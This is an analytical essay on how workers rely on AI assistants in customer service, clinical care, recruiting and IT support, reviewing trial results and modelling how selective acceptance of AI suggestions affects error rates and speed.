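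The results may differ because the tools replace different work. Scout replaces a search through a long record, which takes a lot of time and is easy to hand over. In Kyoto, doctors without AI had templates to write from, so the AI drafts replaced fairly quick work, and the doctors who used them still had to read and correct them. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, a trial with 284 outpatient physicians, is designed to measure how chart summaries affect physicians' time and other outcomes in everyday practice.

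Duke's logs could help show whether clinicians choose AI more often for complex patients, because they link each task to a patient's record. Average time savings do not show this. If clinicians rely on Scout more in complex cases, the records they ask it about should be longer than those they read without it, even among patients seen by the same clinician on the same day.

### Experienced clinicians who spend longer checking

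Staff may spend the time AI saves them on verification. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called AICare with 16 clinicians in China who treat kidney or obstetric patients. AICare charts a patient's risk over time, lists the test results that most influence its estimate, and displays a written assessment from a language model. Each clinician assessed five patients with the tool and five without it, judging the risk of death within a year or of premature birth.

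Usable screen recordings were available for 12 of the clinicians. The nine senior clinicians averaged 132 seconds per patient with AICare and 114 seconds without it, while the three junior clinicians averaged 75 seconds with it and 111 seconds without it. Neither difference is statistically significant, and three people are too few for a reliable comparison.

The recordings show a clearer difference in how the two groups used the tool. Senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk chart an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors. They also switched between past and current data more often (1.7 times compared with 0.4). Zhu and colleagues interpret this as seniors checking the AI's logic against the patient's data, while juniors used its output to organise their own analysis.

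Checking is a plausible reason for the seniors' extra time, but the tool was also new to them, and several participants found its chart cluttered. AICare also had little chance to save reading time in this comparison, because clinicians without it saw the same core data in a static summary and did not have to search through a full patient record.

It is unclear whether the extra checking improved decisions. Among eight kidney specialists and nurses at one hospital, seniors were right in 20 of 25 judgments with AICare and 14 of 25 without it. Juniors were right in 9 of 15 with it and 11 of 15 without it. These differences could be due to chance. The AI alone was right about eight of the ten patients in the test, so the seniors might have done as well by accepting its estimates. Their 80% accuracy therefore doesn't show that they caught its errors.

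Clinicians reported significantly lower mental workload with AICare, even though they were no faster overall. Workers may therefore value an assistant in complex cases because it makes the work less tiring. This could help explain why the agents in Alibaba's survey associated suggestions with complex cases, although there is little sign in the logs that they used suggestions more in those cases.

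### What AI can add in simple cases

Simple cases have little history to read, so waiting for the AI can take longer than doing without it. Scout took a median of 40 seconds to respond. If its answer takes another 20 seconds to read, Scout saves time only on records that would take more than a minute to read, unless the clinician does something else while she waits. One of the San Diego physicians complained that a five-line summary could have been two sentences.

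Workers are also likely to get simple cases right on their own. In the second of the Sydney experiments, participants got 95% of easy items right when they decided alone and 83% when they asked for the algorithm's recommendation. They may have asked mainly about the items they were unsure of, which would explain some of the gap. But the algorithm was right only 70% of the time, so its recommendations were of little use to them.

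Wrong suggestions are easier to spot in simple cases. An agent who already knows how long refunds take can see at a glance whether the suggested reply is right. If it is, sending it with one click may be quicker than finding her own stock reply. That would be a good reason to follow suggestions in simple cases, as some agents in Alibaba's survey said they did, though it would save only a few seconds each time.

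A very accurate assistant could also help workers catch mistakes in simple cases. Suppose an agent's stock answers are right in 95 of 100 simple cases, each case has two possible answers, and the AI's errors are unrelated to hers. If the AI is right 70% of the time, their answers differ in 32 cases, and she is right in about 28 of those, so she should usually keep her own answer. If the AI is right 98% of the time, their answers differ in about seven cases, and the AI is right in about five of them. By checking those seven, she could correct nearly all her errors.

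She would have to look at all 100 suggestions to find the seven disagreements. If each look takes three seconds and each check takes 25, she spends about eight minutes, or roughly 100 seconds per error prevented. That is justified if preventing an error is worth ten minutes of her time, as in the earlier worked cases. She would need much less time if the software alerted her only when her reply conflicted with the suggestion.

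Some cases also only look simple. A customer may ask when her parcel will arrive, and the agent has a stock reply about delivery times. If the courier returned the parcel to the seller yesterday, that reply is wrong, and an assistant that has read the order record can point this out. An agent who has read only the customer's first message will think the case is simple, and will miss the warning if she ignores suggestions in such cases.

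## Can workers tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and what does that do to errors?

Workers tend to accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones, but the difference is usually small. Whether it is large enough to reduce errors depends on how accurate the assistant is and how accurate the worker is without it. A worker who seldom makes mistakes has to be good at spotting wrong suggestions to benefit from the assistant, while one who often makes mistakes may benefit even if she accepts every suggestion.

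### From acceptance to errors

The final error rate E depends on four quantities:

- q, the share of suggestions that are right
- aR, the acceptance rate for right suggestions
- aW, the acceptance rate for wrong suggestions
- h, the worker's error rate when she works alone

A case can end in error in two ways. The worker may accept a wrong suggestion, which happens in a share (1 − q)·aW of all cases. Or she may reject a suggestion, right or wrong, and then make a mistake of her own. She rejects a right suggestion in q(1 − aR) of cases and a wrong one in (1 − q)(1 − aW), and she gets a share h of those cases wrong. Adding the two gives

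E = (1 − q)·aW + h·[q(1 − aR) + (1 − q)(1 − aW)]

Suppose the assistant is right in 85% of cases and the worker gets 8% of cases wrong on her own. The table shows the results over 100 cases for each of four ways she could use the assistant.

| Use of suggestions | aR | aW | Wrong suggestions accepted | Own mistakes | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 8% |
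| Accepts all | 1 | 1 | 15.0 | 0 | 15% |
| Selective | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.3% |
| Hurried | 0.9 | 0.7 | 10.5 | 1.0 | 11.5% |

The hurried worker accepts more of the right suggestions than the selective worker but makes more than twice as many errors. Although her numbers are invented, timers clearly increased over-reliance in the alien-medicine puzzles when people saw the advice first.

Accepting a right suggestion prevents an error only if the worker would have been wrong without it, which is true in 8% of cases. Accepting a wrong one causes an error only if she would have been right, which is true in 92%. The assistant therefore lowers her error rate only if q·aR·h is greater than (1 − q)·aW·(1 − h), or

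aR ÷ aW > (1 − q)(1 − h) ÷ (qh) = (0.15 × 0.92) ÷ (0.85 × 0.08) ≈ 2

A worker has to accept right suggestions about twice as often as wrong ones to avoid making more errors than she would without any suggestions. The selective worker accepts right suggestions 4 times as often as wrong ones, and the hurried worker 1.3 times as often.

The required ratio is exactly 1 when the assistant and the worker are equally accurate. For a new worker who gets 30% of cases wrong alone, it is only 0.41, so she could accept every suggestion and halve her error rate to 15%. Her employer would then want to know whether she does better than that by rejecting some. She does if

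(1 − aW) ÷ (1 − aR) > qh ÷ [(1 − q)(1 − h)] ≈ 2.4

She must reject wrong suggestions at least 2.4 times as often as right ones. If she rejects 80% of wrong suggestions and 20% of right ones, like the worker in the table, her error rate is 11.7%.

### When the worker and the AI fail on the same cases

The formula assumes that the worker's errors are independent of the AI's, so she is wrong in 8% of cases whether the AI is right or wrong. But some cases are hard for both. Suppose all eight of her mistakes per 100 cases fall among the 15 that the AI also gets wrong. Right suggestions then never prevent a mistake, because she would have got those cases right anyway. If she is as selective as before, she accepts three wrong suggestions, rejects the other 12 and gets 6.4 of those wrong. Her error rate is 9.4%, higher than the 8% she would have if she ignored the assistant. If half of her mistakes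 overlap with the AI's, her error rate is 7.0%, and if none do, it is 4.6%.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long texts and deception to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions and a majority vote of the people on 49.9%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be wrong and the majority vote right on about 16% of questions, but the actual figure was 8.9% because their errors overlapped. This implies that the majority vote was wrong on roughly 71% of the questions the AI got wrong, but on only 40% of those the AI got right.

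Some of this overlap comes from mixing easy and very hard questions. On one set of expert-level questions, both people and the AI scored below 20%. A customer-service agent's cases probably vary less in difficulty. The overlap was smaller in some tasks that involved deception, where people detected social manipulation and the AI detected technical threats.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether AI assistance made people more accurate. For the questions on which the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions in this test, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

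This result is better evidence that people failed to correct the AI than that the AI made them less accurate. Xu and colleagues call it over-reliance, but if wrong answers had misled people, their accuracy on those questions should have fallen, and on average it did not. One reason may be that the questions were hard, so people had little accuracy to lose. Another may be that the AI's second answer, which was sometimes right, helped some people while its first answer misled others, although participants tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second even when it was correct. In Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles, wrong advice did lower accuracy, by 15 points.

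The assistance helped most when it made checking easier, for instance by giving people one specific idea to look for in a long text. When checking was tedious, some people accepted a wrong answer instead of checking it. Either could happen when a customer has a long history, depending on whether the agent can tell from the suggestion where to look.

### Choosing the case instead of the suggestion

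The formula also assumes that the worker is equally error-prone in cases where she accepts suggestions and cases where she rejects them. If she uses the assistant mainly for cases she finds hard, she can reduce errors without judging whether any suggestion is right.

Suppose 80 of 100 cases are simple and 20 are complex, and the worker gets 2% of the simple cases and 32% of the complex ones wrong. Working alone, she still has an error rate of 8%. The assistant is right in 85% of each kind of case. If she accepts every suggestion in complex cases and none in simple ones, she makes 1.6 errors in the simple cases and 3 in the complex ones, for an error rate of 4.6%. This is lower than the selective worker's 5.3%, even though she accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often.

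Following suggestions only when busy has no such advantage. Half of her cases might arrive in busy hours, with the same mix of simple and complex cases as at other times. If she accepts every suggestion in those hours and none at other times, her error rate is 11.5%, halfway between 8% and 15%. Agents may therefore reduce errors by following suggestions in complex cases but increase them by following suggestions at peak hours, unless pressure makes their own work much worse.

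Relying on the assistant in complex cases reduces the worker's errors only if it is more accurate than she is in those cases. She is right in 68% of them. If the assistant is right in only 60%, a worker who relies on it there makes 9.6 errors per 100 cases overall.

### How selective Alibaba's agents were

To estimate whether suggestions were right, Ni and colleagues checked whether keywords in them, such as "refund" or "warranty", matched the issue category the agent recorded. Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that did not.

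Together with the overall rate of use, these figures imply that about 65% of all suggestions matched the recorded issue, as did about 69% of the suggestions agents used. If a match meant that the suggestion was really right, agents would be only slightly selective, about 1.2 times as likely to use a right suggestion as a wrong one. An agent who is right 92% of the time on her own would then make fewer errors with the assistant only if it was right more than about 91% of the time.

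But a mismatch is only a rough sign of error. About 7% of suggestions contained none of the keywords, and Ni and colleagues counted them all as mismatches. Another 24% were general messages, such as an offer of help or a note on shipping progress, which they counted as mismatches unless it was the customer's first contact. An agent who greets a returning customer with a general offer of help probably does no harm. A suggestion in the right category can also be wrong, for example if it promises to speed up a refund that the customer has already received.

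If every mismatch were a real error, agents would have sent a wrong suggestion in nearly 7% of chats. But the trial found that customers were no more likely to return with the same issue when agents had the assistant, so many of the mismatched suggestions were probably harmless. Agents had less reason to avoid harmless suggestions, so they may be better at spotting real errors than they appear from these figures.

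Agents could also look more selective than they are because an agent who accepts the assistant's diagnosis may be more likely to record it as the issue, especially if the customer raised two problems in one chat. Ni and colleagues could address both concerns by asking experienced agents to read a sample of chats and judge the suggestions without knowing which ones the original agent used.

The table shows the rates for agents grouped by their average customer rating before the trial.

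| Agents by prior rating | Used when matching | Used when not matching | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% | 3.4 | 1.09 |
| Second fifth | 26.7% | 22.6% | 4.1 | 1.18 |
| Middle fifth | 23.1% | 19.7% | 3.4 | 1.17 |
| Fourth fifth | 19.1% | 16.0% | 3.1 | 1.19 |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% | 4.2 | 1.27 |

The differences are similar in all five groups, so Ni and colleagues see no evidence that the highest-rated agents are better at detecting errors. But in the formula, the ratio matters more than the difference, and the ratio is somewhat higher for the highest-rated agents. They presumably also make the fewest mistakes on their own, so they need a higher ratio to benefit. Even a ratio of 1.27 is well below the 2 that the worker in the example needs.

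Agents also seem to decide quickly. Their recorded decision time averaged between six and eight seconds in every group, which is enough to read two lines of text but hardly enough to study a customer's history. Ni and colleagues conclude from survey answers and comments that top-ranked agents frequently verified suggestions before using them. In the logs, however, the highest-rated fifth took 6.4 seconds on average and the lowest-rated fifth took 7.7. These averages could include a few long checks among many quick decisions, and experienced agents may need less time, but the logs show little sign of regular, careful checking.

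### Whether experience helps

Allen and Choudhury argue in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* that experience makes people better able to judge an algorithm's advice but also more averse to accepting it. This ability grows quickly at first and then levels off, so they expected people with moderate experience to benefit most.

They tested this with 153 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. These workers resolve "help tickets", requests from colleagues to fix a technical problem. The company has more than 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one can take half an hour. A new tool listed the instructions most likely to fit a ticket and could carry them out automatically.

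Most workers received four tickets to resolve by hand and the same four, with small details changed, to resolve with the tool. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but the company did not tell the workers this. They resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% by hand, which is not a significant difference.

The tool's effect varies widely around the average, depending on experience. The table gives the effect on the share of tickets resolved, in percentage points. The first column compares each worker's results with and without the tool. The second uses only the first time a worker saw a ticket, so it compares different workers with each other.

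| Experience in IT | Same worker, all tickets | Different workers, first attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | −21 | −29 |
| More than 3, up to 6 years | +16 | −1 (not significant) |
| More than 6, up to 9 years | +20 | +21 |
| More than 9 years | −5 (not significant) | +5 (not significant) |

The pattern fits the theory, although the gain for workers with three to six years of experience disappears in the second comparison. The loss for newer workers is more surprising, because people who know little would seem to gain the most from advice that is usually right.

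Allen and Choudhury's figures imply that workers accepted about 84% of right suggestions and 63% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.3. They rejected a right suggestion in 14% of tickets and accepted a wrong one in 6%, so under-reliance was the more common mistake.

New and highly experienced workers both tended to reject right suggestions, but apparently for different reasons. The newer workers gave up on harder tickets, which took other people an average of nine minutes longer than the tickets the newer workers attempted. In interviews, they said they didn't know enough to judge the suggestions. The most experienced workers rejected suggestions for easy and hard tickets alike. They said they couldn't blindly run instructions on systems where one change might bring down an important server, because they would be held responsible.

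This evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about results, because it compares workers with each other and relies partly on what they said afterwards. Among tickets that workers attempted with the tool, success rose steadily with experience, as one would expect if experience improves judgement and aversion mainly affects whether people try the tool's suggestion.

The experiment may also understate how useful the tool is. In about four-fifths of the cases where workers rejected a right suggestion, they chose none of the listed instructions and released the ticket. Allen and Choudhury counted these tickets as unresolved, but in normal work someone would then try to resolve them by hand. If workers succeeded at their usual rate of 68%, the tool's overall success rate would rise by about eight points. When a new worker isn't sure whether a suggestion is right, releasing the ticket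 may cause a delay but prevent an error.

### Whether better AI makes people careless

In the models of busy workers, a more accurate assistant gives people less reason to check its suggestions. An earlier experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The right answers were known because the applications used data from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics.

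Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it on eight applications, learning after each one whether their decision was correct. More accurate decisions earned a bonus of up to $20.

Recruiters with the 85% AI made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% AI. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. More experienced recruiters drove these effects.

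Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, calculated the accuracy of each group from Dell’Acqua's regression results.

| Group | Recruiters' accuracy | AI's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – |
| Weaker AI | 75.4% | 75% |
| Better AI | 74.4% | 85% |

The two groups with AI differ by only one point. The recruiters fell much further short of the better AI. They would have reached 85% by accepting every recommendation, so, as Collins points out, they would have done better if they had paid less attention. Their result was the same as if they had followed the AI on about one application in six, chosen at random, and used their own judgement on the rest.

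In Dell'Acqua's model, a person who makes an effort always reaches the right answer. But the recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so more effort would have helped little. In customer service, an agent can often find out what happened by opening the order record, so paying less attention could do much more harm there.

Collins also doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would replicate. The instructions differed in wording as well as in the stated accuracy. One group was told that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other was told that its AI had performed "well" and made "some". The difference was barely statistically significant on the accuracy measure that takes recruiters' confidence into account. Collins has more faith in the finding that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort. The experiment is therefore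 reasonable evidence that people check a better AI less, but weak evidence that they make more errors as a result.

### Errors in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI tool called AI Consult in two large studies that measured errors or their consequences. The tool reads what a clinician enters in a patient's record and comments on possible mistakes. According to iAfrica, it shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a warning and red for a critical safety concern. Clinicians therefore record their own view before they see the advice. Participants did the same in one version of the alien-medicine puzzles, and in that version time pressure raised over-reliance only a little.

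*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study, which Penda ran with OpenAI, the maker of the underlying model. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, which lists OpenAI as a funder, describes nearly 40,000 patient visits across 15 clinics, with clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. Those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians.

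Two patients died during the study, and iAfrica reports that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts. One group of clinicians worked without the tool, so the deaths are examples of under-reliance only if the clinicians treating those patients could see the alerts.

In the second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

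Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated failure rate was lower in the AI group. The adjustment is important because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. The adjusted difference could still be due to chance, as the plausible range runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group to one more.

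Experts also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds that they considered a diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI Consult group, and the odds that they considered a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher.

Better decisions may have had little effect on treatment failure because so few treatments failed in either group. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Or the tool may have improved the notes more than the care, since it prompts clinicians as they write and the experts judged the notes. Some of the prescribing results fit this explanation. Among patients with a high fever, correct antibiotic treatment, including no antibiotics when none were needed, showed no sign of improvement. The rate was 42% in the AI group and 46% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

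Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them. The experts considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

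Over-reliance can explain very few of the 716 unjustified decisions, because only 42 of the 1,000 alerts gave unsafe or inappropriate advice. In most of the unjustified decisions, clinicians must have failed to make full use of sound advice. They rejected the advice completely in at most 232 of them. Even if the experts judged every case of full acceptance unjustified, clinicians followed the advice in part in at least 289. The error formula does not cover partial acceptance, such as ordering the recommended test but keeping the wrong prescription, because it treats each suggestion as either accepted or rejected.

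The experts may also have been too harsh. They judged each decision afterwards and could see the AI's advice, while the clinician saw the patient in person and may have known facts missing from the record, such as that the patient could not afford another test.

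## How much faster does selective use make the work?

Access to Alibaba's assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that access to an AI assistant helped technical support agents resolve 15% more issues per hour. The two assistants did different work, and the gain also varies with the worker's skill, the difficulty of the case and how busy the worker is. An assistant that saves time on the average case can even make customers wait longer.

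### The effects of access and use at Alibaba

Comparing chats in which agents used a suggestion with chats in which they didn't would give a misleading measure of the benefit, because low-rated agents used the assistant most. Chats with a suggestion could get worse ratings than other chats even if suggestions helped everyone who used them.

Random access avoids this problem, because the groups with and without the assistant contained a similar mix of people who would take to it and people who would ignore it. Ni and colleagues compared how the two groups' work changed once the trial began, which gives the effect of access. They then estimated the effect of use, in essence by a division:

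effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use caused by access

Access raised the daily rate of use by about 25 percentage points, so the effect of use is roughly four times the effect of access.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's issue | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
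| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returns with the same issue within three days | no change | no change |

Identifying the issue takes 36 seconds on average, from the start of the chat until the customer confirms the problem, so access saved about three seconds at this stage. The estimate for the whole chat, which lasts almost eight minutes, is less certain. Allowing for statistical error, access shortened chats by between 0.1% and 2%. The estimated effect of use on chat length rose from 4.1% to 7.2% when Ni and colleagues averaged chats by the hour instead of by the day.

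Agents with the assistant also replied faster near the end of the chat, when the assistant no longer offered suggestions. They spent as much time typing as before, but customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures. A customer who reads an accurate description of her problem can answer "yes" instead of explaining it again, which could account for both the time saved and the better ratings.

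Alibaba uses repeat contacts to judge whether an agent solved the customer's problem. Customers returned within three days after 38% of chats, and the estimate rules out a change in that rate of more than about 0.4 percentage points from access to the assistant. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not give agents any new powers. Even a quicker and friendlier agent cannot give a refund that the platform's rules do not allow.

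Agents with the assistant did not handle significantly more chats per day than those without it in any of the five groups by prior rating, and in the lowest-rated group they handled slightly fewer. But a 1.1% time saving would allow an agent only about one extra chat every five days, which is too little for the trial to detect. The number of chats also depends on how many customers arrive and how the platform assigns them.

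### Why the effect of use is not a forecast

The estimated 4.1% reduction in chat length comes from agents who chose to use suggestions and chose which chats to use them in. It therefore does not show that Alibaba could shorten chats by the same amount if it made agents use a suggestion every time.

Suppose an agent uses suggestions in 25 of 100 chats and saves 20 seconds in each. In the other 75 she has a stock reply ready, and using the suggestion would take five seconds longer. Access to suggestions saves her 500 seconds per 100 chats, or five seconds per chat. Dividing that by the 25% of chats in which she uses them gives an effect of use of 20 seconds. If her employer forced her to use every suggestion, she would save 500 seconds but lose 375, leaving a gain of 1.25 seconds per chat, a quarter of the gain when she chooses.

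The estimate also provides no information about agents who had the assistant but never used it, the people a rule would affect most. Ni and colleagues say their study cannot identify the best level of use, because agents chose when to use suggestions.

The division also assumes that access changes an agent's work only through the suggestions she sends. Ni and colleagues support this assumption by showing that agents who never sent one had no significant change in their work. This evidence is convincing for the time to identify the issue, which rose by an estimated 1% for these agents but fell by 7.9% for all agents with access. It is less convincing for the other outcomes, because the ratings of agents who never sent a suggestion rose by an estimated 0.039 points, almost the same as the 0.042 for all agents with access, and their chats became an estimated 0.8% shorter. These estimates are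 too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but they are just as compatible with an effect as large as everyone else's. Agents almost certainly identify issues faster because they use suggestions, but the higher ratings could partly have another cause, such as reading the diagnosis.

### Gains and losses by prior performance

The effects of access differ greatly between agents, which the averages don't show. The table shows the effect of access for agents grouped by their average customer rating before the trial. Estimates marked "ns" are not statistically significant.

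| Agents by prior rating | Time to identify issue | Length of chat | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 | 0.0 points (ns) |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | −1.6% (ns) | +0.19 | −0.1 points (ns) |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 | −0.2 points (ns) |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | +0.3% (ns) | −0.02 (ns) | −0.3 points (ns) |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | +1.3% (ns) | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

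Every group identified issues faster, but only the lowest and middle fifths had clearly shorter chats. Ratings rose a great deal in the lowest fifth but fell in the highest, where customers also came back more often.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way the highest-rated agents worked. They measured time away from a chat as the gap between two of an agent's messages there when she wrote to another customer in between. Using the assistant lengthened this time by 27% for the highest-rated fifth of agents, though the estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The time fell for the lowest, middle and second-highest fifths. The highest-rated agents were away longer, and took longer to reply, in the later stages of the chat, when the suggestion was no longer of use. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 points, quite possibly because customers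 gave up waiting and started again, while later repeat contacts hardly changed.

This may happen when an agent opens a chat with one click, sees that it is under control, turns to another customer and takes too long to come back. Switching to a chat that is just starting does not set the best agents apart, however. It accounted for about half of the highest-rated agents' switches and 60% of switches in the lowest fifth.

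Ni and colleagues tested four other explanations and found little support for them:

- The highest-rated agents might get harder cases or worse suggestions. But refunds made up about 77% of chats in every group, and suggestions matched the recorded issue about as often. Such broad categories could still hide harder disputes.
- They might rely too much on poor suggestions. But they used the assistant less than low-rated agents did, and they used matching suggestions more often than mismatched ones.
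- They might spend too long deciding whether to use a suggestion. But their replies were not significantly slower at the start of the chat, when suggestions appear.
- They might have more chats to deal with. But they had no more chats open, and handled no more per day, than highly rated agents without the assistant.

The test for over-reliance compares the best agents with the worst, but it matters more how a suggestion compares with what the agent would have written herself. Under the error formula, the same suggestions can improve a weak agent's work and worsen a strong agent's, even if both accept them equally often. The best agents could therefore lose quality without being more careless than their colleagues.

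Luck could also explain part of the pattern, through what statisticians call regression to the mean. Agents averaged about 37 rated chats in the four weeks before the trial, and ratings vary so much that chance alone could easily move an agent's average by 0.3 points. Some agents were in the lowest fifth only because they had a bad month and would have improved anyway, while some in the highest fifth would have slipped.

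Comparing agents only with others in the same fifth would remove the problem of regression to the mean, and Ni and colleagues say that random assignment provides this comparison. But the regression they report has a baseline for each agent and each day, and they list no term for how each fifth would have changed without the assistant. The results suggest that this term is missing. Among agents with the assistant, the average rating in the lowest fifth rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect is 0.81. If that effect is right, the lowest-rated agents without the assistant did not recover. In the highest fifth, the average fell by 0.16 and the estimated effect is −0.28, which implies that the highest-rated agents without the assistant got better. Regression to the mean would instead raise the ratings of the lowest fifth and reduce those of the highest fifth, even without the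 assistant.

The estimated effects of use also seem too large for two lines of text at the start of a chat. For the lowest fifth of agents, the estimate is +2.14 points, which would raise their average from 2.18 to 4.3, above that of the best agents.

The gains in the lowest fifth and the losses in the highest are therefore probably smaller than they appear in the table. The same doubt applies to the time agents spent away from chats. Long absences were associated with low ratings before the trial, so agents who happened to have few long absences were more likely to land in the highest fifth. Ni and colleagues could settle this by publishing the ratings of each fifth in the group without the assistant, before and during the trial. The average effects for all agents do not have this problem.

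### A larger gain in technical support

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much larger average gain at a company that sells business software. Most of its support agents work in the Philippines and help owners of small American businesses. A typical chat lasts about 40 minutes, and agents spend much of that time working out what is wrong. The AI assistant suggests replies throughout the conversation and links to technical documents.

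The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people could train agents to use it. Managers chose who went first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's work after getting access with the change among agents who did not have it at the time. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, since managers may have picked agents who were about to improve. The 22 agents who got access in an earlier, small randomised pilot had gains of similar size. But the records no longer list the pilot's control group, so those gains were also measured against other colleagues.

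Agents resolved 0.30 more issues per hour, from a baseline of 1.97. The average chat became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter. Shorter chats alone would let an agent handle about 9% more chats per hour, but the actual increase was 15% because agents also handled more chats at once. The share of problems they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction stayed the same.

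The fairest comparison with Alibaba is chat length, which fell by 8.5% in technical support and 1.1% at Alibaba. A tool that helps with diagnosis can save more time on a 40-minute technical problem than on an eight-minute chat about a refund, where the agent may spend much of the time waiting for the customer or the seller. Alibaba's assistant also helped only at the start.

The pattern by skill is similar. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth got no faster and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. To check for regression to the mean, Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted issues resolved per hour for agents of low, medium and high skill, and productivity rose in all three groups. This result gives some independent support to the idea that suggestions can make the best agents' work slightly worse, though the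 plot concerns speed more than quality.

Agents who followed a larger share of the assistant's suggestions had larger productivity gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided agents into fifths by the share they followed in their first month with the assistant. Productivity rose by about 10% in the lowest fifth and by close to 25% in the highest.

The company gave agents access to the assistant, but each agent decided how often to follow its suggestions, so the first group might not have gained 25% by following more of them. Agents who followed suggestions often may have been improving for other reasons, such as being keen to learn. Their cases may also have suited the assistant best. In that case, all agents could already have been following about the right share of suggestions, and following more would not have helped them.

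Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who at first accepted few suggestions accepted more over the following months. This partly answers whether they had good reasons for accepting so few, because agents with good reasons should have kept their acceptance low. The increase shows that agents came to like the suggestions more, but not that the suggestions made them more productive. The most skilled agents also followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their conversations declined slightly.

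Agents also worked faster during outages, when the assistant gave no suggestions, than they had before getting it. The improvement was larger for those who had followed its advice closely, and they had apparently learned from it. Where this happens, access also improves chats in which an agent uses no suggestion, so dividing the effect of access by the rate of use would exaggerate the effect of a single suggestion. Learning probably mattered less in Alibaba's four-week trial.

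### When a busy period or a complex case increases the gain

Reading advice takes time, so a worker who considers each suggestion carefully may be no faster with it. In the joke experiment by Snyder and colleagues, people with an algorithm served customers faster than people without one only when the line was long and the algorithm was good. They were no faster in the other conditions, although working faster would have earned them more.

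*Algorithm Reliance* attributes part of this to how long participants thought about the advice. Those with a long line and a good algorithm served customers faster than the others, even counting only the cases where they used its advice. A worker can accept a recommendation after a glance, or she can work out her own answer first and compare the two. If her own answer takes 12 seconds and the comparison takes four, she needs 16 seconds with the algorithm and 12 without it. Snyder says in a University of Michigan article that workers have to trust an algorithm before they will take its advice quickly.

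The better algorithm improved the jokes people recommended, whether or not it saved them time. An employer who tracks only how often workers accept suggestions would miss this improvement, and tracking only speed might lead the employer to drop a tool that improves the work.

A field experiment at Instacart shows how the time saved can vary in a real workplace. Instacart is an American company whose gig workers collect and deliver customers' groceries. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, by Knight, Mitrofanov and Netessine, studied the company's "wayfinding" tool, which shows workers where products are and suggests a route through the store. The experiment covered nearly 6,000 workers in about 160 stores and assigned access to the tool at random, according to *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

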